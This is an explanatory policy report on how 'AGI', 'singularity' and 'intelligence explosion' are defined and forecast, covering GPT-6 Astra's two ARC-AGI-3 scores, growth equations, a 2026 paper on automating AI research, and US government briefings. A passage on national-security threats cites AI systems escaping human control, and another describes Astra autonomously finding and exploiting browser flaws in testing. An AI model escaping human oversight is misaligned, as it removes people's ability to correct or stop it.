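Researchers with less at stake in the launch also disagreed, more about the meaning of "general" than about what Astra can do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that AGI came years ago, with the first large language models. He treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. Those early models were barely articulate, but he counts them as general because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, another veteran of the field, thinks today's systems still fall short on generality, because a truly intelligent system would learn far more from far less data. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term, had been using Astra and found that it was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't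 do himself.

People can also easily credit one model with another model's work. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a major open question in mathematics. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it. The proof may be strong evidence of OpenAI's progress, but it is weaker evidence about the product Brockman was describing.

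By November the claims had moved on to superintelligence. An Anthropic mathematician announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859, with the company's model Claude. Elon Musk responded that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that there was still no car able to drive itself anywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. LeCun was treating physical skills as a requirement, which many definitions of AGI no longer did by then.

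### Why Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Much of the argument over Astra concerned ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the nonprofit ARC Prize launched in March 2026. It puts an AI system into simple games it has never seen, without instructions. The system has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win. Humans can solve all of the games, and ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to measure how many actions people need. The benchmark reflects ARC Prize's definition of AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

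According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7 percent under one set of conditions and 99.9 percent under another. The main difference was the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. A language model can't play a game by itself, so the harness sends it a description of the current position, passes its chosen move to the game and sends back the result. The harness also controls how much of the model's earlier work is available at the next step.

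ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between steps, it keeps the notes the model saves and discards the rest of the model's reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using them.

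Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent under the Provider Adapter, well above its best Standard score at maximum effort. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. On the games Astra solved under both harnesses, it used 49 percent fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) with the Provider Adapter.

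Both scores are legitimate. The Standard score is the right one for comparing companies' models, while the Provider Adapter score is a better guide to what a customer could get from Astra. The Provider Adapter score is also arguably fairer to the model, since the human players could remember their last move. OpenAI had been making a similar argument since July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solving all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

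The comparison that spread after the launch, 99.9 percent for Astra against 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed results from two different setups. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the first figure came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness, and admits that the outlet had published the comparison itself. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

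ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" but said it was not claiming the model is AGI. It had warned at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither. It also expects a future AGI to solve the games under the Standard harness, which Astra did not fully do. Despite these warnings, the benchmark's name could mislead officials. One who hears that a model scored 99.9 percent on "ARC-AGI" could easily conclude that it is 99.9 percent of the way to AGI.

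### One model against six definitions

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats a score of 100 percent on its cognitive test as AGI. The test covers ten domains, each worth ten points. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. A model that scores zero in that domain can reach at most 90 percent overall.

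Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades AI systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. To reach the second level, "Competent AGI", a system must match the median skilled adult on most tasks, and "Expert" requires the 90th percentile, according to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). The framework covers only non-physical tasks, according to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024).

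The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, sets a higher bar. In its June 2026 survey, AGI had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage instead listed ten very different tasks, of which an AI should complete at least eight.

The table applies these definitions, along with OpenAI's charter and the profit threshold, to GPT-6 Astra, the model the September claims were about. The latest model is now GPT-6.2 Astra, according to thezvi in *AI #197*.

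| Definition | Requirement | GPT-6 Astra | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous; outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Undecidable | There is no list of the work and no threshold for "most"; the published tests cover samples of computer work |
| Reported profit threshold | Able to generate about $100 billion in profits | Not met, counting profits earned | As of March 2026, OpenAI did not expect to break even until 2030 |
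| DeepMind's Levels of AGI, "Competent" | Matches the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks | Undecidable | The framework does not specify the tasks; the lower "Emerging" level is met |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% across ten cognitive domains | Undecidable for now | No published score for Astra; GPT-5 scored 57% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Not met | One exception is enough, and Astra still fails many office tasks |
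| Marcus and Brundage | At least eight of ten listed tasks | Not met | Marcus counts one or two |

The three "undecidable" verdicts have different causes. Anyone with access to Astra could run it on Hendrycks and colleagues' tasks and publish a score, but testing could not settle whether it meets the charter definition. The available results are mixed. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on a test of operating a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for its predecessor. It scored 59.3 percent on realistic office tasks and 41.4 percent on automating workflows with several steps. These scores are impressive for software that works largely alone, but they don't show whether Astra outperforms an employer's staff.

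"Not met" is the safest verdict in the fifth row, because that definition says "every" and a single exception is enough to fail it. The verdict in the last row depends on a count by Marcus, who helped write the test and disputes the claim that AGI has arrived.

Current AI systems don't clearly meet any definition of AGI in the table. Brockman and Huang may have had another definition in mind, but neither stated one. Current systems do meet Agüera y Arcas's definition, but the chatbots of 2023 also met it, so it can't explain why September 2026 should be the turning point.

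Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a similar exercise on a stylised claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on cognitive tests or on learning new skills did not, and economic definitions were indeterminate without evidence that machines had replaced workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve some caution. The overall pattern matches what happened with Astra.

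### How the definition moves the forecast

Forecasts also vary with the definition of AGI. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050. A briefing could present any of these as "the date when forecasters expect AGI", though they span 22 years.

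Much of the gap comes from how each forecast defines AGI. Metaculus's weaker version requires a limited set of abilities, and the stronger one adds robotics. The Institute's criterion covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and its 2050 figure applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. The experts gave that an 80 percent chance, which implies roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. An official who heard "the experts say 2050" would probably assume the chance was at least 50 percent.

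The most recent forecast gives one of the earliest dates. Inc. Russia reports that in late November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent after a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics. It adds that many of the results still lacked independent verification. Legg's forecast refers to what he calls the "natural minimum bar" for AGI, an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. In October the former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner said that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, which is earlier than Metaculus's forecast for "weakly general AI".

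Differences in definition explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often disagree widely even when they use the same definition. Rewording a question without changing the definition can also move the answer by ten to 15 years. Sarma and colleagues are more confident about the direction of change, because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. In the large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier in a single year. Briefers can therefore say with more confidence that forecasts have been getting shorter than that AGI will arrive in a particular year.

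### Whether policy needs the word

If nobody can say whether AGI has arrived, officials may do better to watch for particular dangers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) offers a plan of this kind. Hendrycks also led the work on the AGI score, which Schmidt co-authored. The paper identifies three threats to national security: rival states that use AI to gain a decisive military advantage, terrorists who use it to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control.

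Governments could act against each of these threats now, without first deciding whether AGI has arrived. They could track advanced chips, protect models from theft, and expect developers to prevent malicious use. A model that can help a terrorist create a dangerous virus needs safeguards even if it performs badly at unrelated tasks such as accounting.

OpenAI handled Astra's hacking abilities in much this way. The company said the model had crossed the "Critical" threshold in its safety framework, meaning it could find unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems and build working attacks largely by itself. In testing, it found and used two unknown flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's browser. OpenAI restricted the most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users, a decision that did not depend on whether Brockman was right about AGI.

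*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues on scientific grounds against making AGI the field's guiding aim, and collects widely differing definitions of the term. One requires flexible, general intelligence with reliability comparable to a person's. Another requires an AI to surpass the smartest humans at all cognitive skills, which most researchers would call superintelligence.

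The main reply is that a list of dangers includes only those somebody thought of. General improvement tends to produce abilities nobody predicted, and an official watching for viruses and cyberattacks may miss them. thezvi makes this argument after US security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, writing that anyone who claims AI will do only a certain list of things is "reasoning from a bad premise". Governments also have to plan for schools, tax and pensions, and for that they need some way to talk about the overall trend, not just individual dangerous capabilities.

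Even the national security strategy needs a general term, and it is built around superintelligence. It proposes that states deter one another from "destabilizing" AI projects by threatening sabotage. To decide whether a rival's project is destabilising, a state has to judge how its general abilities will develop, which involves much of the same uncertainty as AGI.

Some researchers would rather improve the definition of AGI than drop the term. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, argues that poor measurement makes it harder for policymakers to design effective governance. It proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults on ten cognitive faculties, and Kahn reports that a system would have to match the median person on all ten to qualify. This would improve on "human-level", but the owner of a leading AI company would still set the standard by which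 the public judges its products. Aguilera Briones argues that governments should ask who wrote a definition, who gains from it, and who may certify or revise it. Microsoft gained a similar protection, at least on paper, in October 2025, when it got OpenAI to accept an outside panel.

Sarma and colleagues suggest the more practical step of agreeing in advance on observable events that would make a government revise its plans. Their examples are AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks on their own, and AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Both avoid the word AGI and track the general trend better than a list of weapons does. The second has a weakness, because the companies doing the research are best placed to measure how much is automated and may not want to share the figure.

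## What "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" tell an outsider

If AI systems did most AI research, each generation could help build the next one sooner. Researchers call the runaway version of this an intelligence explosion. Many people also call it the singularity, but that word is older and has meant several things. An official who hears it in a briefing could take it to mean any of three things, each of which could happen without the other two: that nobody can foresee what comes next, that machines have started to improve themselves, or that people will merge with machines.

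### Where the words came from

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to his friend John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about technology advancing ever faster, towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as they knew them could not continue. The remark does not mention intelligent machines. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, for example by becoming infinite. An essential singularity is a kind where the function comes near every possible value arbitrarily close to the point, so knowing that you are close barely helps you predict the function's value. Ulam may have used the phrase loosely, but it suits a claim about unpredictability.

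Seven years later Good added a feedback loop, in which an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He did not use the word "singularity", although History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits him with the idea. He was also assuming that improvements would not keep getting harder to find. If they do, the sequence could slow down.

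Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, combined the two ideas in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, and the human era to end soon afterwards. He thought the future would become unpredictable because minds greater than ours would be shaping it, and noted that von Neumann seemed to mean only ordinary technological progress. Vinge saw AI as one possible route to superhuman intelligence, along with large computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human brain.

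In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea of the singularity as a merger of human thought with technology. He described it as a period of very rapid change and dated it to 2045.

These differences matter to a government. Someone worried about Good's feedback loop would want to know how much of their research the leading AI companies have automated. Medical device regulators would probably be the first to deal with Kurzweil's merger. Von Neumann's remark covers accelerating change of every kind, so it doesn't point to any particular agency.

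Recent press use is closest to Good's. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026) explained the singularity as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution. An AI tool that saves the engineers of the next model a few hours a week would meet this definition, but it would not make the future impossible to foresee.

### The mathematics behind the metaphor

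A simple equation shows when a feedback loop runs away. Let A be the capability of AI systems, and suppose that more capable systems speed up their own improvement:

dA/dt = kA^p

The left-hand side is the rate at which capability grows. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent p determines how strongly existing capability feeds back into growth. Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year.

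If p is between 0 and 1, growth is polynomial. With p = 0.5, for example, A = (1 + t/4)², where t is the time in years. Capability keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. If p = 1, growth is exponential: A = e^(0.5t), which doubles about every 1.4 years. If p is above 1, A reaches infinity after 1/((p − 1)k) years. With p = 1.5, that is four years, and A = 1/(1 − t/4)².

| Years | A with p = 0.5 | A with p = 1 | A with p = 1.5 |
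|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

In the last column, the first doubling takes about 1.2 years and each later one takes 71 percent as long as the one before. The times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into four years, and the end of that period is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Exponential growth never reaches one, however fast it is, because its doubling time stays the same. Kurzweil accepted that growth would stay finite mathematically but argued that it would still look like a rupture in history.

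After one year, the figures in the three columns are still close. An official with a year of noisy data could not tell which curve the technology was on, and would have much less time to respond once the difference was obvious.

No real system reaches infinity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that growth can head for infinity on a fixed date only if the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. If building each generation of AI took at least three months, at most 16 generations would fit into four years. Each might be a huge advance on the last, but the total advance would be finite. Ord also notes that growth can be faster than exponential and still never reach infinity, as when the growth rate itself doubles every year.

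Physical limits remove the infinity, but they don't necessarily make the change slow. Suppose the laws of physics capped A at 1,000 times its starting level. The curve with p = 1.5 would hit that cap after about three years and ten months, less than two months before the equation gives infinity. Someone who dismisses the singularity because nothing grows for ever is right that A can't become infinite, but whether the next few years will be calm depends on how far away the limits are.

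### Two texts for lay readers

Sexton (2025) wrote *What is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity?*, a five-minute memo for policymakers, in May 2025 for Third Way, a centre-left think tank in Washington. He first defines the singularity as the point where AI surpasses human intelligence and can improve itself better than humans can, and later as the threshold at which superintelligence emerges. He connects the two definitions by arguing that AGI would be as smart as any human, so it would know how to improve itself at least as well as humans do, and would quickly lead to superintelligence.

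Sexton assumes that p in the equation is above 1. But thousands of people already work on improving AI, and adding one AI of equal ability would hardly change the pace. The effect depends largely on how many copies of the AI can run, how fast they work and whether improvements get harder to find.

Sexton grants that experts disagree on what counts as AGI and may never agree. He also reports an "emerging consensus" that AGI should come by the end of the decade, citing a single New York Times article in an endnote. When discussing what lawmakers should do, he assumes that the singularity is "either underway or imminent".

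His case for action relies heavily on China. He calls building superintelligence risky and letting China build it first even riskier, and argues that if American companies stopped, Chinese ones would gladly take their place. His recommendations are much more ordinary. He wants to keep developing AI, protect people from bias and related harms, and put AI to practical use. These are reasonable policies for a useful new technology, but they don't address how anyone would control a machine that improves itself better than people can, which a legislator who took the definition seriously would probably ask about first.

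Sexton also writes that the word comes from astrophysics, where he says it means the event horizon of a black hole. The event horizon is the boundary from within which light cannot escape, and the singularity lies inside it, where the equations of general relativity give infinite values. The physics mistake is minor, but it changes the metaphor from a point of infinite growth to a border that nobody can cross back over.

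Altman used the same image less than two weeks later. He began his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* by declaring that humanity was past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started. He then described a much less dramatic future. He expected AI to produce novel insights in 2026 and thought capable robots might follow in 2027, but he expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. He wrote that progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but that it is "one smooth curve".

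A smooth exponential curve, the p = 1 column of the table, has no singularity. The event horizon suits Altman's argument better, since someone falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing on crossing it. But he also wrote that we might do a decade's research in a year, or even a month. That would be an intelligence explosion, and it seems unlikely to be gentle. Readers are more likely to remember the title, "The Gentle Singularity", than that passage, and the title helps a company that needs the public to accept rapid change.

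### The September 2026 paper

On 28 September 2026, five days after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the UN Security Council, 22 researchers published a warning for policymakers, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). It defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. The definition does not require infinity, AGI or a merger with machines. The co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, so they have inside knowledge and a stake in how governments respond.

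The paper concentrates on software because a company can use a better model for research almost at once, while new chips and data centres take years. It estimates that one leading company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, assuming that AI systems have reached expert level in AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and in one set of tests an AI model used about 500,000 tokens on a task that ran for up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction.

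Whether such a workforce would set off an explosion depends on a quantity called r, the returns to research effort. It measures how much extra research labour speeds up progress relative to how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and gradually fades if it is below 1. This is the same dividing line as p = 1. The averages that Chan and colleagues use for r correspond to a p of about 1.39.

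They then calculate how fast progress could accelerate once AI research is fully automated. The first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, progress is ten times faster than today, so a year's worth of advances at today's pace takes about five weeks. The calculation assumes that r stays constant and that no other bottleneck appears.

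This result is fragile. If the doublings kept shrinking at the same rate, the model would reach infinity after about 19 months, so the tenfold speed-up comes within about two months of the point where the equation breaks down. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have checked such models only against growth of a few percent a year. The central estimates of r, for three areas of AI research, run from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the three the 90 percent credible interval extends below 1. The estimates may also be too high, because computing power was growing quickly in the years the data cover, and some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers. Other gaps in the data could make them too low. For example, most of the estimates leave out improvements developers make after an AI model's initial training.

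Other obstacles are even harder to assess. The limited evidence suggests that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if research experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they have to. Large training runs can take three months or more, the kind of delay that matters in Ord's analysis. Some research tasks may also prove hard to automate. Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is possible and consistent with the evidence, which they call preliminary and sometimes mixed.

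### What the press kept and dropped

Two accounts published on the same day give very different impressions of how close an intelligence explosion is. The Brazilian outlet Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) reports that the explosion has not begun but that the newest systems are probably nearing the turning point. Olson (2026) reports in Axios (*"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*) that the authors consider an explosion far from certain.

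Both statements have a basis in the paper. Chan and colleagues write that the gains from using AI in AI research are likely approaching the threshold needed to trigger an explosion. In a note, they explain that the research behind this concerns a weaker condition, under which AI can keep speeding up its own progress without more people or computing power. An explosion requires that condition, but meeting it does not guarantee one. Exame left out this distinction, which readers would miss if they skipped the notes. Olson's own phrase, "far from certain", fairly reflects the authors' doubts, and he lists the main obstacles. Earlier in the article, however, he writes that AI models able to automate their own improvement "will create" an explosion. That omits the condition that r must be above 1, and the paper's title is only a question about what would happen if automation had this effect.

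Exame's account of the five-week figure explains that progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half if nothing held the process back, but not that this period starts at full automation. A Brazilian official reading it that week would have counted forward to March 2028. The actual starting date is unknown, and full automation may never happen. *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article by 董 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, includes full automation and steady returns in the text, but its headline mentions only that a year of progress may in future take five weeks.

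Chan and colleagues do give a date for a different claim in the paper, writing that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest that by mid-2028 AI will be able to automate research projects lasting months. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, for The Next Web, keeps the most important word, "tentative", but omits the assumption that the length of task AI can complete will go on doubling about every three months, as it has since 2024. At that rate, it would grow about 128-fold in the 21 months to mid-2028. At the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months, it would grow eightfold.

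In South Korea, the iNews24 article *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026) reports that the researchers think AI could automate most such projects within two years. Two years is a fair rounding of mid-2028, but the article drops the word "tentative" and presents an extrapolation that the researchers mention with caution as their own judgement. The word "most" probably comes from another sentence in the paper, which forecasts the automation of most AI research within "a few years", so the article gives a broader claim a firmer deadline.

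Some accounts changed the meaning of "intelligence explosion". ABC Color's *22 gurús de la IA piden normas* (2026), from Paraguay, tells readers that advances which used to take years now take months, as if the explosion had already happened. The Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets mostly translates the term correctly, but at one point it has the authors warn about an "information explosion", which usually means a flood of published material. Neither error is surprising, since the term is hard to interpret without the argument behind it.

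The research centre GovAI, where the lead author Alan Chan works, also dropped some of the paper's conditions in a summary addressed to policymakers, "including heads of government". The summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, keeps the word "preliminary" but names only two obstacles that the feedback loop could overcome: diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. It leaves out computing power, on which the paper calls the evidence mixed, so a minister who read only the summary would have missed one of the best reasons for doubt. It also calls the resulting systems "superintelligent", while the paper mostly uses "superhuman" and notes that a system could be superhuman in some fields and not in others.

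Surveys are also hard to use in a briefing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*, 53 percent of machine learning researchers in a 2023 survey thought an explosion was at least 50 percent likely. The question was whether a feedback loop could make technological progress in general more than ten times faster within five years, once AI did most research and development. Chan and colleagues discuss progress in AI itself, which could speed up long before medicine or manufacturing does. An adviser who quoted the 53 percent as support for the September paper would be combining two different predictions.

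Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems, which would allow better estimates of r. However, CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report for policymakers, found no consensus on whether AI progress will accelerate or plateau. It warns that new data may not resolve the disagreement, because experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works and can interpret the same data as supporting either view.

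## Telling governments that AGI was near, 2024 to 2025

Experts disagreed about whether AI progress would speed up, but from late 2024 governments heard from advisers, company heads and political leaders that AGI, or something close to it, might be only a few years away. A date within a politician's current term matters far more to them than one in the 2040s, because they will make the decisions and may get the credit.

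Most of these statements are on record. What each of them caused is much harder to establish.

### The call for a "Manhattan Project"

In November 2024, the first key recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. The Commission, which Congress created in 2000, advises on the security implications of trade with China but cannot make policy.

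The proposal had two concrete parts. Congress would give the government authority and money for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the highest priority in US defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. The proposal gave little other detail, and Martina and Tong (2024) noted in a Reuters report, *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, that the Commission gave no specific investment strategies.

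The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", then added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first half matches how many researchers use the term AGI, while the second is close to Bostrom's superintelligence. On this wording, legislators who thought they were funding a machine equal to people would be funding one that surpasses even the most capable people at every task. The Commission also called for a race to AGI without estimating when it would be reached.

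The Commission's evidence that China was racing to build AGI was thin. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the recommendation, the Commission found that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, and that China was having "mixed success". The chapter's key findings on AI do not mention AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* said on the day of publication that the call rested on "threadbare evidence". In April 2026 Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI and wanted to put AI to use.

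Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the project, explained his reasons to Axios (2025) the following February. He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was further ahead than they thought. This is an argument for acting without evidence. It can be reasonable when a surprise would be very damaging, but it applies equally well to any technology in which China might be ahead. Asked about the risk of humans losing control of AGI, Kuiken said he would rather the US government had it than the Chinese government. He accepted that there were risks to confront along the way, but his answer addressed who should own AGI rather than whether anyone could control it.

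The text, the vote and Kuiken's role are documented, but whether the AI industry inspired the proposal has to be inferred. Kuiken said AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed", which suggests he took the goal from the companies. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells to the government. Neither fact shows that a company asked for the recommendation.

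The proposal also gained authority as others repeated it. The Decoder's headline, *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, attributed an advisory body's proposal to Congress, although the article itself identified the source correctly. An official abroad who saw only the headline would have thought that the United States had decided to race to AGI.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has kept its definition of AGI, which its paper *Two Loops* (2026) cites in a box of key AI concepts. But the rest of the paper warns that China could build AI advantages, even without the most advanced chips, by using open models across its factories and collecting the data. A country could do that without attempting AGI.

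### Altman's call to Trump

In January 2025, a few days before Donald Trump's inauguration, Sam Altman spoke to him by phone for 25 minutes. Altman told him that the industry would achieve AGI during the Trump administration, according to Kang and Metz's New York Times report from that February, *How Altman sidestepped Musk to win over President Trump*. Altman also said that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had completed a $100 billion deal to build data centres, so that they could reach AGI before Chinese competitors.

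Kang and Metz attribute this account to three unnamed people familiar with the call. The Japan Times (2025) carried the same story, so it is not a second source. CNBC's own reporting, published by NBC Philadelphia, cites an unnamed source who confirmed a long conversation about AI on the Friday before Trump took office. The call itself is therefore fairly certain. The AGI forecast depends on Kang and Metz's three sources, but it is easy to believe because Altman had already made it in public. Keegan (2025), in *Altman*, reported on 6 January that Altman had told Bloomberg AGI would arrive while Trump was in office, and had admitted changing what he meant by the term.

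Nobody has reported which definition of AGI Trump heard, if he heard one. Kang and Metz define it as the moment when technology matches human intelligence, but that is their own explanation for readers. CNBC's source recalled that Trump was especially animated about building AI in the United States instead of China, and about what that could do for jobs and confidence during his administration, neither of which requires an understanding of AGI.

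The day after the inauguration, Trump announced the data centre deal, called Stargate, with Altman standing behind him, and described it as the largest AI infrastructure project in history. Stargate had been in the works for months, and the partners timed the announcement so that Trump could take credit for it. The call may have won Trump's support for the plan, but the plan was not a result of the forecast.

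An earlier remark by Trump is more suggestive of OpenAI's influence. According to The Daily Beast, Altman and OpenAI met Trump in Las Vegas in June 2024 and stressed the need to lead China in AI. Days later Trump told the podcaster Logan Paul that the United States had to "take the lead over China". The timing fits, but Trump had been talking about beating China for years and could have got the idea from many other people in Washington.

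### What the Biden White House expected

Ben Buchanan, who had been President Biden's special adviser on AI, gave an interview to the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein in March 2025, two months after leaving office. It appeared as *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. Buchanan said the administration had been building a foundation for something that would arrive after its term, when the next team would have to deal with it.

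The interview is the clearest public account of what people in that administration expected, but it is one White House adviser's recollection, and its title attributes those expectations to "the government". Forum readers disputed that attribution. One argued that a government that really believed the forecast would have taken drastic action. Another thought a government was too large and incoherent to know anything much more complicated than a few headlines.

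Listeners also could not tell what kind of system Buchanan expected, because the definition of AGI changed during his conversation with Klein. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, traces the changes. The definition starts as doing basically anything a person could do behind a computer, "but better", narrows to "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems", widens to almost any cognitive task, and ends as systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio objects that the last version could cover calculators and automated telephone switchboards. The objection is a little unfair, since Klein and Buchanan obviously meant something more ambitious.

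Klein pressed Buchanan on why the government had asked for little more than shared safety data if the most transformative technology in history was two to three years away. Buchanan replied that it was consistent to "draw the lines on the graph" and expect powerful AI soon without having a 14-point plan for 2027 or 2028. He defended the limits on selling advanced chips to China as a good step to take early, and said the AI Safety Institute would leave the next team better prepared.

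His answer is logically sound, because someone can forecast an event without knowing how to deal with it. But it was less useful as a briefing, because he was asking policymakers to take the forecast seriously and could tell them little about what to do. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* made this complaint in its title.

In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Gary Marcus agreed that AGI would matter a lot when it came, but wrote that Klein was too certain that it was imminent. Marcus later disputed that AGI had arrived.

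### AGI in US defence law

Congress took a far smaller step than the Commission had wanted. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. The committee must prepare policy for adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that approach or achieve AGI, and for limiting their risks. It must also study where the technology is heading and what adversaries are doing.

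The act therefore treats AGI as a possibility to plan for, without ordering the Pentagon to build it or assuming a date. The committee has until the end of January 2027 to report to Congress, so it is too early to judge how substantial the planning will be. The act's wording is closer to what advocates of preparation were asking for than to the race the Commission recommended, but this is weak evidence of their influence and doesn't prove that any particular briefing worked.

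### "Next year" in Brussels

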